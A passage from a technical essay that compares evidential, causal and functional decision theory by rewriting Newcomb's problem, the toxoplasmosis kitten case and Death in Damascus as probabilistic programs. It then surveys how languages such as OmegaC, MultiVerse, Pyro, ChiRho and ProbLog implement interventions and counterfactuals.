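urge     ← CASE parasite OF
             infected ↦ 0.9 strong + 0.1 weak
             healthy  ↦ 0.1 strong + 0.9 weak
act      ← CASE urge OF
             strong ↦ 0.875 pet + 0.125 not
             weak   ↦ 0.125 pet + 0.875 not
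```

The utilities are the same as before. These numbers, chosen for illustration, preserve the original correlation, so infected agents still pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. What changes is that the modeler can now add an observation of the urge before evaluating the acts:

| | Petting | Not petting |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not observe its urge | −7 | −2 |
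| Agent observes a strong urge | −8 | −9 |
| Agent observes a weak urge | 0 | −1 |

After `OBSERVE(urge = strong)`, the infected runs have probability 0.45 and the healthy runs 0.05. Observing that the agent pets the kitten multiplies both numbers by 0.875, and observing that it doesn't pet the kitten multiplies both by 0.125, so the probability of infection is 0.9 either way. The strong urge is evidence of infection, but once the agent has observed it, the choice provides no further evidence, and petting the kitten is now worth 1 more than not petting it.

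The defense works only if the urge accounts for nearly all of the correlation. Suppose infected agents give in to a strong urge 90 percent of the time and healthy agents only 60 percent, so that giving in is further evidence of infection. For an agent with a strong urge, petting is then worth about −8.3 and not petting about −6.9, so an EDT agent again leaves the kitten alone. The defense also requires that agents with a strong urge sometimes resist it. If they always petted the kitten, an agent that noticed such an urge could not calculate an expected value for not petting it.

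The defense is a problem for those who favor EDT because it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If the same variable is added to the common-cause program for that problem, EDT takes both boxes, provided that the agent can observe the inclination the predictor relied on and that this inclination explains the whole correlation. To get both petting and one-boxing out of EDT, a modeler has to assume that the agent knows its own motives better in the kitten problem than in Newcomb's problem.

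### Transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what is in both boxes before it chooses. Di Lavore and Román report that EDT "still prescribes one-boxing", but MacDermott and colleagues conclude that it prescribes taking both boxes, because an agent that knows the contents learns nothing about them from its own act. In their graph, the agent's decision rule influences both its choice and the prediction, so the choice is evidence about the prediction. Observing the prediction blocks this path.

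The constraint program with the $1 and $10 boxes shows what the disagreement rests on. Since the prediction determines the contents, seeing the $10 corresponds to adding `OBSERVE(prediction = one)`, and seeing an empty box corresponds to adding `OBSERVE(prediction = both)`. The evidential values are:

| | Before looking | After seeing the $10 | After seeing an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor, one box | $10 | $10 | undefined |
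| Perfect predictor, both boxes | $1 | undefined | $1 |
| 80% predictor, one box | $8 | $10 | $0 |
| 80% predictor, both boxes | $3 | $11 | $1 |

Before the agent looks, the values are the same as with an opaque box, and one-boxing is better. Once it has looked, two-boxing is worth $1 more whatever it saw, provided the predictor is fallible. Leike and Everitt find the same pattern with the original payoffs and an error rate of 0.01. After the agent sees a full box, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. After it sees an empty one, the values are $1,000 and $0.

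The general formula of Di Lavore and Román conditions on the act alone and sums over everything the agent might have seen. MacDermott and colleagues condition on both the act and what the agent has seen. The second calculation is the usual form of EDT, in which an agent uses all its evidence, and it is the one that matters to someone standing in front of a full box. The first shows which act would be better news to someone who has not yet looked. With a perfect predictor, the two calculations do not strictly conflict. An agent that sees the $10 can condition only on taking one box, because two-boxing now has probability zero, so the agent has no second act to compare.

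Seeing the money is the extreme case of being confident that it is there. Suppose the box is opaque again and the predictor is 80 percent accurate, but the first line of the program draws the prediction "one" with probability 0.98. One-boxing is then worth about $9.95 and two-boxing about $10.25. The agent's choice is still evidence about the contents, but it is too weak to outweigh the extra dollar, so an EDT agent takes both boxes without looking inside.

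MacDermott and colleagues also define an *updateless* version of EDT, which conditions on the agent's whole decision rule and leaves out the observation. They use the original payoffs and a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. An agent that takes one box if it sees the million, and both boxes otherwise, can expect $990,010, compared with about $11,000 for an agent that always takes both. Updateless EDT therefore takes one box when the million is visible. Di Lavore and Román reach the same verdict, but their formula assigns values to single acts and cannot represent a rule that treats full and empty boxes differently.

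An agent that takes one box when it sees that the box is empty, and both boxes when it sees that it is full, would falsify every prediction of its choice. In the constraint program with a perfect predictor, this rule leaves no runs. The softer constraint leaves some runs, but the predictor is wrong in all of them, despite its nominal accuracy of 80 percent. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the contradiction by changing what the predictor forecasts. It fills the box if it expects the agent to take one box *upon seeing a full one*. This agent would take both boxes in that case, so the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent takes only the empty box, and the forecast is still correct.

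## Computing the causal choice by intervening on the program

To find the causal value of an act a, the modeler replaces the statement that draws the choice with the constant a, reruns the program and computes the expected utility. The modeler then does the same for every other act, and CDT recommends the act with the highest value. For one-boxing in the first common-cause program for Newcomb's problem, the result looks like this, with the running list on the right:

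```
box    ← UNIFORM{full, empty}     1/2 (full)         1/2 (empty)
choice ← one                      1/2 (full, one)    1/2 (empty, one)
payoff ← PAY(box, choice)         1/2 ($1,000,000)   1/2 ($0)
```

The expected payoff for taking one box is $500,000. With `choice ← both`, the outcomes are $1,001,000 and $1,000, so the expected payoff is $501,000. In the toxoplasmosis problem, half the runs are infected whatever the agent does, so petting the kitten is worth 0.5 · (−9) + 0.5 · 1 = −4 and not petting it is worth −5. Leike and Everitt's code returns the same four values.

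| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Newcomb, both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Petting the kitten | −7 | −4 |
| Not petting the kitten | −2 | −5 |

The predictor's error rate no longer matters, because it was part of the deleted statement. If the box is full with probability q, one-boxing is worth q · $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so q affects the amounts but not the ranking. In Neal's example with two groups of people, the predictor fills the box about 31 percent of the time, so the causal values are about $311,000 for one-boxing and $312,000 for two-boxing.

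The causal calculation never divides by the probability of the act, so it also works for acts that the original program rules out. In the simulation program, if the agent knows it is running the one-boxing code, intervening to make it two-box leaves the box full. Two-boxing then has a value of $1,001,000, whereas its value under EDT is undefined.

Observations the agent makes before choosing stay in the program. If the agent has noticed a strong urge to pet the kitten, CDT values petting at −8 and not petting at −9. These values are the same even if infected agents give in to the urge more often than healthy ones, which is when the tickle defense fails.

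### Observations that come after the choice

Substituting a constant is not enough when the program observes something that the act can affect. The constraint program of Di Lavore and colleagues draws a prediction and a choice independently and then observes that the prediction was correct. For the predictor that is right 80 percent of the time, replacing the choice with a constant and keeping the rest of the program gives:

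| | `choice ← one` | `choice ← both` |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining runs | 0.4 ($10), 0.1 ($0) | 0.4 ($1), 0.1 ($11) |
| After rescaling | 0.8 ($10), 0.2 ($0) | 0.8 ($1), 0.2 ($11) |
| Expected payoff | $8 | $3 |

These are the evidential values because the correlation comes from the observation, which is still in the program. The deleted statement was a uniform draw that did not depend on anything, so deleting it removed no correlation.

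In graph terms, the prediction and the choice are both causes of the match, and observing a common effect makes its causes dependent. Reuben Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* illustrates this with a woman who gets food poisoning after eating lunch and dinner at two unconnected restaurants. If she learns that the lunch was fine, she should suspect the dinner more. Stern calls a choice "exotic" if the agent already has evidence about its outcome. An agent in the constraint program has such evidence because it knows in advance that its choice will probably match the prediction.

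Stern's *The Chances of Choices* describes a case with the same structure. An oracle has told a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. If she fixes her act and keeps the oracle's evidence, the genetic condition is less likely if she smokes, which seems to be a reason to start. But smoking cannot change the baby's genes, so CDT should recommend not smoking.

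To get CDT's answer, the modeler has to condition first and intervene afterwards:

1. Run the original program, including its observation. After rescaling, each match has probability 0.4 and each mismatch 0.1.
2. Keep the resulting distribution of the prediction, which is 0.5 for "one" and 0.5 for "both".
3. Set the choice and compute the payoff from that prediction, without repeating the observation.

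One-boxing is then worth 0.5 · $10 + 0.5 · $0 = $5, and two-boxing is worth 0.5 · $11 + 0.5 · $1 = $6. This calculation is counterfactual because it finds what the payoff would be under a different choice, given what the agent has observed. Some probabilistic programming languages have built-in operations for such calculations.

The program does not specify what to hold fixed in the third step, so the modeler has to decide. Holding fixed whether the prediction and the choice match, instead of the prediction itself, would make the prediction change with the choice and give $8 and $3 again. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, describes a football coach who wonders after a lost game what would have happened if he had called a run instead of a pass. He could ask what would have had to go differently earlier in the game for him to call a run. But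 if he wants to call better plays in future, he should hold the earlier game fixed and ask only about the effects of the call. CDT also evaluates a choice only by its effects, so the modeler should hold the prediction fixed, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem acts before the agent chooses.

Deleting the observation altogether would also give $5 and $6 here, but only because both initial draws are uniform. Suppose the program draws the choice "one" with probability 0.9. Conditioning on the soft observation then raises the probability of the prediction "one" from 0.5 to 0.74, and the causal values become $7.40 and $8.40. An agent that expects to take one box and knows the predictor is usually right has reason to think the box is full, and deleting the observation would discard this information.

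In the third step, the observed fact may also stop being true. If the predictor is perfect, setting the choice to "both" makes the prediction wrong in half the runs. A causal decision theorist can accept this, because the observation is about what actually happens, not what would happen if the agent acted differently.

However, causal decision theorists do not all treat such facts the same way. In another of Stern's cases, an oracle reveals that your lungs will blacken. Smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and you would enjoy everything else about it. If the modeler recomputes the state of your lungs after changing your choice, not smoking lowers the risk of cancer. If the modeler keeps the lungs blackened, smoking has no downside. Stern finds standard versions of CDT that take each approach.

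### Two readings of one diagram

*Monoidal Context Theory* (Román, 2023) derives both recommendations in Newcomb's problem from a single diagram of three parties exchanging messages. The agent sends a choice. The predictor sends a prediction and later learns the choice. The third party, the stage, passes on these messages and computes the payoff. The transparent box contains €1, and the opaque box contains €1,000 or nothing.

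The two readings differ in what the predictor can do when it learns the choice. In the evidential reading, it compares the choice with its prediction, and the run fails if they differ. In the causal reading, no process can fail, so the predictor can only discard the news. If the agent takes one box with probability q and the predictor forecasts this with probability r, the expected payoffs in euros, before any rescaling, are

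evidential: 1000 · q · r + (1 − q) · (1 − r),
causal: 1000 · r + (1 − q).

The causal total is highest at q = 0, which means taking both boxes. For the evidential total, Román assumes that the first term is much larger than the second and concludes that the agent should take one box. Román needs this assumption only because the total has not been rescaled. Without rescaling, two-boxing has the larger total if r is below about 0.001. After rescaling, one-boxing is worth €1,000 and two-boxing €1 for any r strictly between 0 and 1.

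The causal reading reaches CDT's verdict by removing the correlation between the choice and the prediction. Román's agent and predictor have no common source of information, so a predictor that discards the choice can be right only by luck, and EDT would then take both boxes as well. In the common-cause program, no process fails and the predictor is accurate, yet the two theories still disagree. Román's readings therefore differ more in what the predictor can do than in how the agent chooses. Román claims only to have moved the debate to whether the agent may use its own action to "reason acausally about the predictor".

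### Replacing a call or a definition

In the simulation program, the modeler can intervene on the agent's call of `AGENT` or on the procedure itself, which also changes the prediction:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the agent's call | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Replace the definition of `AGENT` | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Replacing the call favors two-boxing, while replacing the definition favors one-boxing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) objects that CDT is underspecified, and this program gives a concrete example, because the instruction "intervene on the act" leaves open which of the two the modeler should replace.

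CDT in its usual form replaces the call. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the other option, which they call functional decision theory (FDT). According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a CDT agent intervenes on a physical fact about how its body behaves, and an FDT agent on a logical fact about how its decision function behaves. MacDermott and colleagues draw the evidential, causal and functional operations on the same graph of Newcomb's problem.

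### When the causal value depends on the agent's expectations

The probability of the hidden state can depend on what the agent expects to do, and in "Death in Damascus" this affects CDT's recommendation. If the merchant, who values survival at 1,000 and loses 1 by fleeing, thinks he will flee with probability p, a program for his situation is:

```
plan   ← p flee + (1 − p) stay
death  ← CASE plan OF
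           flee ↦ Aleppo
           stay ↦ Damascus
choice ← plan
```

Intervening on the last line leaves Death in Aleppo with probability p. The merchant survives in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, and the other way round, so the causal values are

staying: 1000 · p,
fleeing: 1000 · (1 − p) − 1.

| Merchant's probability of fleeing | Causal value of staying | Causal value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
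| 0.1 | 100 | 899 |
| 0.4995 | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 99 |

A merchant should flee if he expects to stay, and stay if he expects to flee. Once he notices that he is following this advice, his expectation changes and the advice reverses. The two acts are equally good only at p = 0.4995. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's expectation about its own choice changes both causal values by the same amount, so two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more.

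EDT doesn't have this instability, because its values for staying and fleeing don't depend on p, as long as both acts have nonzero probability. The theories also disagree about tossing a coin that Death cannot foresee. Di Lavore and Román show that EDT recommends the coin. The coin's causal value is the average of the causal values of staying and fleeing, which is always 499.5, so CDT never strictly prefers it. Under CDT, a merchant who is 90 percent sure he will stay rejects the coin in favor of fleeing to Aleppo, which he values at 899, even though Death's perfect prediction means that Death will be there if he goes.

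Besides replacing the last line of the program, a modeler who applies CDT to such a problem therefore has to specify what the agent believes about its own choice and whether it updates this belief while deliberating.

### Is an act an intervention?

So far, EDT and CDT have used different operations on the same program. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), have both theories use conditioning, EDT on the act itself and CDT on an intervention that brings it about. To represent this, the modeler can add a variable that sometimes overrides the normal process behind the choice:

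```
box      ← UNIFORM{full, empty}
override ← 0.98 none + 0.01 one + 0.01 both
choice   ← CASE (override, box) OF
             (one, any)    ↦ one
             (both, any)   ↦ both
             (none, full)  ↦ 0.99 one + 0.01 both
             (none, empty) ↦ 0.01 one + 0.99 both
```

Observing `choice = one` gives $980,200, and observing `choice = both` gives $20,800, so an agent that conditions on its act takes one box. Observing `override = one` gives $500,000, and observing `override = both` gives $501,000, so an agent that conditions on an override takes both boxes, without replacing a statement in the program. This works because the override has no causes in the program, so observing it alone provides no evidence about the box.

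Someone facing Newcomb's predictor has little reason to believe in such an override, since the predictor has been right about nearly everyone else. According to Stern, a two-boxer could reply that only an intervention is a genuine choice, and that norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should choose as if it were intervening, even if it is confident that it is not. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) revisits and extends the original proposal.

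In a blog post, *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz raises three objections. The first is that there may be no override to condition on. If the agent's disposition fully determines its choice, and the predictor makes mistakes only because it sees that disposition imperfectly, then `override` in the program is always "none". Schwarz argues that the agent would still face a decision, just as a robot does, and that decision theory should not require it to have a kind of free will that is independent of all prior causes.

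Even when something does override the disposition, the agent may not control it. For example, random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles could make it reach for one box. They would count as interventions in the technical sense because they are independent of the prediction, but it would be odd to evaluate the agent's options by conditioning on events it doesn't control.

Schwarz's remaining objection, which he takes from Stern, applies to agents that are unsure which causal model is true. Let I be an intervention and O a good outcome that I does not affect. The agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. Under one, I and O each have probability 0.9, and under the other, each has probability 0.1. They are independent under both hypotheses. But learning that I has occurred raises the credence of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of O rises from 0.5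 to

0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82.

An agent that conditions on interventions would therefore bring about I to get an outcome, even though it knows that I has no influence on that outcome. Stern gives a more everyday example with two weather forecasters, one of whom is right. The first gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8 each, and the second gives them 0.4 each. Rain in New Orleans is evidence that the first forecaster is right, so it should raise your credence in bad air in Shanghai from 0.6 to about 0.67, although the two have no causal connection.

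Replacing a statement in the program avoids all three problems. It does not require anything in the world to be overridden, and it does not treat the act as evidence for a hypothesis. In Schwarz's example, setting I to a constant leaves the probability of O at 0.5. But a causal decision theorist who replaces statements is no longer conditioning on anything, so evidential and causal decision theorists again disagree about how to calculate expected utility. The objections therefore count against Glymour and Meek's diagnosis of the dispute more than against CDT.

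Schwarz's own remedy was to return to the older theory of Lewis and Skyrms, in which the agent averages over causal models, weighting each by its credence in that model before the act. For Newcomb's problem, one model would make the opaque box certainly full and another would make it certainly empty. Two-boxing does better in both, so the theory recommends it without using interventions.

He partly withdrew this proposal after talking to Stern. Schwarz explains in *IDT again* that if a model makes the box certainly full, its contents no longer vary with the prediction, and a standard axiom for causal models then forbids an arrow from the prediction to the box. With a single model in which the predictor is merely reliable, conditioning on the act leads back to one-boxing. This difficulty arises from requiring each hypothesis to be an orthodox causal model. It doesn't affect the causal values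 above, because the CDT formula treats the contents of the box as values of a hidden state within one model.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to rescue the original idea by assuming that each option has the same objective chance immediately before a genuine choice. In Schwarz's example, the probability of I would then be 0.5 under both hypotheses. Learning that I had occurred would favor neither hypothesis, so the probability of O would stay at 0.5. Stern argues that an assumption of this kind would repair Glymour and Meek's argument, but leaves open whether it is true. The assumption conflicts with the ordinary view that upbringing and character make some choices more likely than others.

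In earlier work, Stern argued that agents may also be unsure whether they are intervening, and that a decision theory should guide them too. As an illustration, one simple method is to average the causal and evidential values of each act, weighted by the agent's credence that it is intervening. With the values in the table at the start of this section, such an agent takes one box unless it is more than about 99.9 percent sure that it is intervening, and pets the kitten if it is more than about 83 percent sure. An agent that is 95 percent sure therefore takes one box and pets the kitten, the two choices that Everitt and colleagues count as winning. But this result depends on the size of the million-dollar prize. With the $1 and $10 boxes and a predictor that is 80 percent accurate, the threshold is about 83 percent in both problems, so an agent that is 95 percent sure takes both boxes.

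## How programming languages carry out interventions and counterfactuals

Replacing the line that draws the agent's choice is easy when every line of a program runs once. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) points out that causal graphs correspond only to such straight-line programs. With branches, loops or recursion, changing one value can alter which lines run afterwards. A language with a built-in do-operator therefore needs a rule for finding the variable the user wants to change. To answer counterfactual questions, it also needs a rule for which random draws stay the same.

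### Infer, change, rerun

Suppose an agent in the common-cause version of Newcomb's problem took one box and found $1,000,000. How much would it have had if it had taken both? To answer this, the modeler first rewrites the program so that all the randomness enters through variables without causes:

```
box    ← UNIFORM{full, empty}
error  ← 0.01 yes + 0.99 no
choice ← CASE (box, error) OF
           (full, no)   ↦ one
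           (full, yes)  ↦ both
           (empty, no)  ↦ both
           (empty, yes) ↦ one
payoff ← PAY(box, choice)
```

The probabilities are the same as before, but `choice` and `payoff` now follow from the two random inputs, `box` and `error`. Judea Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps:

1. Infer the random inputs from the evidence. Observing `choice = one` and `payoff = $1,000,000` leaves a single run, with a full box and no error. Its probability of 0.495 rescales to 1.
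2. Change the program by replacing the statement for `choice` with `choice ← both`.
3. Rerun the changed program with the inferred inputs. The box is still full, so the payoff is $1,001,000.

As in the constraint program, the evidence has to come before the change, because `OBSERVE(choice = one)` would reject every run in which `choice ← both` had already been executed. If the modeler knows only that the agent took one box, that box is full with probability 0.99, and the agent would have received $991,000 on average by taking both.

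In Newcomb's problem, an agent that took both boxes and found $1,000 would have had nothing if it had taken only the opaque box. An evidential decision theorist can accept such counterfactuals and still deny that they should guide the choice.

Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, give an example in which observing, intervening and asking a counterfactual question produce three different probabilities. The season is spring or summer with probability 0.5, and otherwise fall or winter. In spring or summer, a sprinkler beside a road is on with probability 0.7 and it rains with probability 0.1. In fall or winter, the sprinkler is always off and it rains with probability 0.6. The road is slippery if it rains or the sprinkler is on.

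| Question | Probability that the road is slippery |
|---|---|
| The sprinkler is off. Is the road slippery? | 0.48 |
| Someone switches the sprinkler off. Is the road slippery? | 0.35 |
| The sprinkler was on and the road was slippery. Would it have been slippery with the sprinkler off? | 0.10 |

Seeing the sprinkler off is evidence that it is fall or winter, when rain is common, but switching it off is no evidence about the season. In the counterfactual question, the sprinkler was on, so it must be spring or summer. Had it been off, only rain could have made the road slippery.

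### Running two worlds at once

The first step can be expensive, because it produces a joint distribution over all the random inputs. In 1994 Alexander Balke and Pearl found a way to avoid storing it, the *twin network*. It contains two copies of the model, one for the actual world and one for the counterfactual world, and both use the same random inputs. In Newcomb's problem, the twin program continues after the four statements above with:

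```
choice' ← both
payoff' ← PAY(box, choice')
OBSERVE(choice = one)
OBSERVE(payoff = $1,000,000)
RETURN(payoff')
```

The observations apply only to the actual world, so they do not contradict the intervention. They change the probabilities for `payoff'` because both payoffs depend on the same `box`. The counterfactual is now an ordinary question about a longer program, which any inference method for such programs can answer.

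The two worlds must share their random inputs, as an example from Wang, Stein and colleagues, in *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, shows. A car has fuel with probability 0.8 and a working battery with probability 0.9, and it needs both to start. This morning it did not start. Would it have started if someone had refueled it the night before? It would have if the battery was working, and the probability of that, given the failure, is

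0.9 · 0.2 / (1 − 0.9 · 0.8) = 9/14 ≈ 0.64.

Drawing a new battery for the counterfactual world would give a probability of 0.9 and ignore the observed failure. Inferring the two inputs separately would also be a mistake. Given the failure, the fuel was fine with probability 2/7 and the battery with probability 9/14, but they cannot both have been fine. If a program drew them independently with these probabilities, the car would start in 18 percent of the reruns even with nothing changed.

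Kiesel and colleagues build twin programs in ProbLog, a logic language whose programs consist of independent random facts and rules that derive everything else from them. An intervention on a proposition deletes every rule that can derive it and, if the new value is "true", adds the proposition as a fact. There may be several such rules. Rain, for example, has one for spring and summer and another for the rest of the year. Kiesel and colleagues prove that their twin programs give the same results as Pearl's three steps if the rules have exactly one solution for every setting of the random facts, before and after any intervention. Programs without circular rules always meet this condition.

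A twin program is about twice as long as the original. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, keep a single copy. They delete the rules that derive the changed proposition and insert its new value wherever another rule uses it. In their experiments, this reduced inference time by 35 percent compared with twin programs. (Their listing of the twin method gives each world its own random facts, although their text correctly says the worlds share them.) It is less clear how a single copy can handle evidence about the effects of the changed variable. In Newcomb's problem, the rewritten program would contain only the payoff from two-boxing, which is never $1,000,000, so it would have no variable for the actual payoff to condition on.

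### What the user can change

Several languages build the copy automatically. Tavares and colleagues designed OmegaC, an extension of the earlier language Omega. *MultiVerse* (Perov, Graham and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for programs written in Python. ChiRho adds causal operations to Pyro, a general probabilistic programming language also based on Python.

| Language | What the user can change | How the two worlds share randomness |
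|---|---|---|
| ProbLog with twin programs | Any proposition that the rules derive | Both copies of the rules use the same random facts |
| OmegaC | Any named variable in scope, including functions | Both runs read the same random inputs |
| MultiVerse | Named random variables | The second run reuses draws from the first, except downstream of the change |
| Pyro | Named random draws | The user passes the inferred values to the changed model |
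| ChiRho | Points that the modeler has marked in advance | Both worlds use the same value until a change separates them |

In OmegaC, a random variable is a function of a single object, ω, that contains all the random inputs of a run. Running the function twice on the same ω, once with a change, gives a counterfactual. Suppose a player picks the number 1, the program draws a number from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two differ by at most 1. The player loses, so the number drawn was 3, 4, 5 or 6. A pick of 4 would have won against 3, 4 or 5, so the probability that the player would have won by picking 4 is 3/4. With a fresh draw, it would be 3/7.

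OmegaC stores definitions instead of values, so a program can change a variable after other variables have used it. In most languages, a program that sets x to 0 and then y to x stores 0 for y, and changing x later doesn't affect y. OmegaC keeps the definition of y as x and computes y only when needed, so `y | do(x → 1)` gives 1. Tavares and colleagues prove that no local rewriting rule could add this operator to the original language, so it is more than shorthand. As a demonstration, they infer a car's speed from one frame of video and ask whether the driver would still have hit a pedestrian while driving at the speed limit. The crash still happens in most of the simulated reruns.

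In OmegaC, function names are also variables, so a user can intervene on either the agent's choice or the function `AGENT` in the simulation version of Newcomb's problem. MultiVerse and Pyro can intervene only on named random variables, so the user would have to rewrite the program to replace `AGENT`.

OmegaC can also express both ways of applying CDT to the constraint program with the $1 and $10 boxes and the 80 percent predictor. For two-boxing, they give:

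```
(payoff | do(choice → both)) | match      $6
(payoff | match) | do(choice → both)      $3
```

On the first line, the observation is about the actual choice, while on the second line the change also applies to the observation. One-boxing has a value of $5 on the first line and $8 on the second. Whether this agent takes one box or two therefore depends on where the user puts the parentheses.

MultiVerse carries out Pearl's steps approximately. It runs the program many times and weights each run by how well it fits the evidence. It then repeats each run with the intervention applied, keeping the run's weight and all the draws that the intervention cannot affect. It redraws random statements downstream of the intervention, so the modeler has to write their noise as a separate variable if it should carry over.

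Such noise variables make evidence harder to match, because a random guess will rarely produce exactly the observed value. MultiVerse solves this by computing the noise from the observation. For example, if y is the sum of x, z and some noise, the noise must be y − x − z. In a test on a model of this kind, 1,000 samples from Pyro were equivalent to about 15 independent samples without this method and 823 with it. In MultiVerse, 1,000 samples were equivalent to 885.

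Perov and colleagues also compared the two systems on 1,000 randomly generated causal models, each with 15 random variables, for which they could compute the exact answers. With 5,000 samples, the average error was 0.0053 for MultiVerse and 0.0072 for Pyro. After adjusting for the number of processors, MultiVerse took about a fourteenth as long per sample as Pyro. They tested an early version of Pyro and note that a user could make it more efficient by reusing its records of earlier runs.

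Pyro implements interventions with *effect handlers*. Every random draw in a model has a name, and a handler is code wrapped around the model that can intercept a draw and supply a different value. An intervention requires only one handler. For a counterfactual, the user also has to infer the inputs and pass the inferred values back into the wrapped model.

ChiRho automates these steps. Wang and colleagues rebuilt its central ideas in Haskell and presented their work at a workshop in January 2026. In their version of the car example, the modeler marks the fuel as an intervention point. When a user sets it to "true", the fuel has two values, one for each world, while the battery keeps a single value. The program then computes whether the car starts in each world. The model's type lists its intervention points, so a user can see in advance which changes it allows.

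An older proposal, *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (2019), has no such restrictions and defines an intervention as any procedure that edits the program's code. The paper leaves open whether this could work for counterfactuals too. An arbitrary edit can add, remove or reorder random draws, so it is unclear which draws in the edited program should keep their old values.

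### Naming the act and matching the draws

An operator that intervenes on named variables cannot change a value that has no name. In the expression `2*(x + 2)`, for example, OmegaC can change `x` but not the sum `x + 2`. It also cannot change a variable inside a function from outside that function. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, Tavares and colleagues therefore added a function that returns the patient's state unchanged at every time step, solely so that later interventions could replace it. The replacement can change the state at one time step and return it unchanged at all others, so an intervention can target a single pass through a loop.

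Leaving a variable out of a program can change what CDT recommends. Suppose a modeler shortens the simulation program for Newcomb's problem by writing `payoff ← PAY(box, AGENT(code))`, with no variable for the choice. The distribution of payoffs stays the same, but the nearest thing left to intervene on is `AGENT`. Because `AGENT` also produces the prediction, CDT would then recommend one box. To get the usual causal answer, two-boxing, the modeler has to give the choice its own variable.

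Even with the right name, a change can make a program use the same random input for a different purpose. An example program from Tavares and colleagues builds a random five-digit number and multiplies it by a random factor. If the program takes its random inputs from a numbered list, the digits use inputs 1 to 5 and the factor uses input 6. If a user then asks what the result would have been with four digits, the changed program uses the same list but takes the factor from input 5, which determined a digit in the actual run.

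OmegaC avoids this by labeling each draw with its place in the program and the number of times the run has reached that place. The factor's label then doesn't depend on the number of digits. Repeated draws from the same place are still matched by their order. If a program simulates a queue of customers and a change removes the first one, the second customer gets the first one's random inputs, unless the modeler labels the draws by customer.

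Some random draws occur in only one of the two worlds. Suppose a guard tosses a coin whenever someone takes both boxes, and confiscates the $1,000 if it lands heads. An agent that took one box and found the million never faced this coin, so the actual run gives no evidence about how it would have landed. The agent's counterfactual payoff from taking both boxes is therefore $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, with probability 1/2 each. In OmegaC, the coin already has a value in ω, even if the actual run never reads it. MultiVerse assumes by default that every run makes the same random draws, and users can supply labels for more complicated programs.

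### A logic of counterfactuals for programs

Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard used logic to study programs as causal models. According to Tavares and colleagues, Ibeling and Icard introduced computable structural equation models, which can have infinitely many variables, and proved that a set of axioms for counterfactuals is sound and complete. OmegaC covers similar models, but gives the user operations for computing counterfactuals instead of axioms for reasoning about them.

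A typical axiom in logics of this kind is *composition*. It says that if y would be 5 after some intervention, then also setting y to 5 changes nothing else. In Newcomb's problem, if the box would be full after an intervention on the choice, filling it by a second intervention has no effect on the payoff. Ordinary programs can violate this axiom, because they can assign several values to one variable:

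```
x ← 1
y ← x
x ← 0
```

At the end, x is 0 and y is 1. But if x is held at 0 throughout the run, y is also 0, so setting x to the value it would have had anyway changes y. The axiom holds again if the two assignments to x are treated as assignments to different variables. The core of OmegaC rules out such cases by forbidding a program to redefine a name already in use.

### Equal distributions, different interventions

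As with the reversed arrow between infection and petting, two programs can have the same distribution of results and still respond differently to an intervention. Two lines are enough:

```
Program A:   x ← UNIFORM{on, off}      Program B:   y ← UNIFORM{on, off}
             y ← x                                  x ← y
```

In both programs, x and y are on together with probability 1/2 and off together otherwise. After `do(x = on)`, y is certainly on in program A, but in program B it is still on with probability 1/2. *Two types of do* (Stein, 2024) gives a similar example with a machine and a lamp, in which a common cause is a third possibility.

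Programs that agree about every intervention can still disagree about counterfactuals. In both of these programs, a coin determines the result:

```
Program C:   coin   ← UNIFORM{heads, tails}
             result ← coin

Program D:   coin   ← UNIFORM{heads, tails}
             result ← CASE switch OF
                        on  ↦ coin
                        off ↦ OPPOSITE(coin)
```

In both programs, the result is heads with probability 1/2 however someone sets the switch, so no experiment that sets the switch and records the result can distinguish them. But suppose the switch was on and the result was heads. If the switch had been off, the result would still have been heads in program C but tails in program D. Stein therefore lists three kinds of model. A joint distribution is enough for questions about associations, a Bayesian network for interventions, and a structural causal model, which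 specifies how the random inputs produce each variable, for counterfactuals.

The usual causal value in Newcomb's problem does not depend on such details, because the box's contents and the choice fully determine the payoff. But a compiler that treats programs with equal distributions as interchangeable could replace program A with program B and change the causal values without warning.

### Cutting a diagram and grading it

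String diagrams, which show each process as a box and each value as a wire, offer another way to define interventions precisely. Bart Jacobs, Aleks Kissinger and Fabio Zanasi introduced *string diagram surgery* in 2019 with an example about smoking. A hidden factor influences both smoking and cancer, smoking produces tar in the lungs, and tar can cause cancer. To intervene on smoking, they cut out the box that produces it, discard the hidden factor that went into the box, and feed a fair coin toss into the outgoing wire. Since smoking now has no causes in the diagram, conditioning on it gives the same result as setting it.

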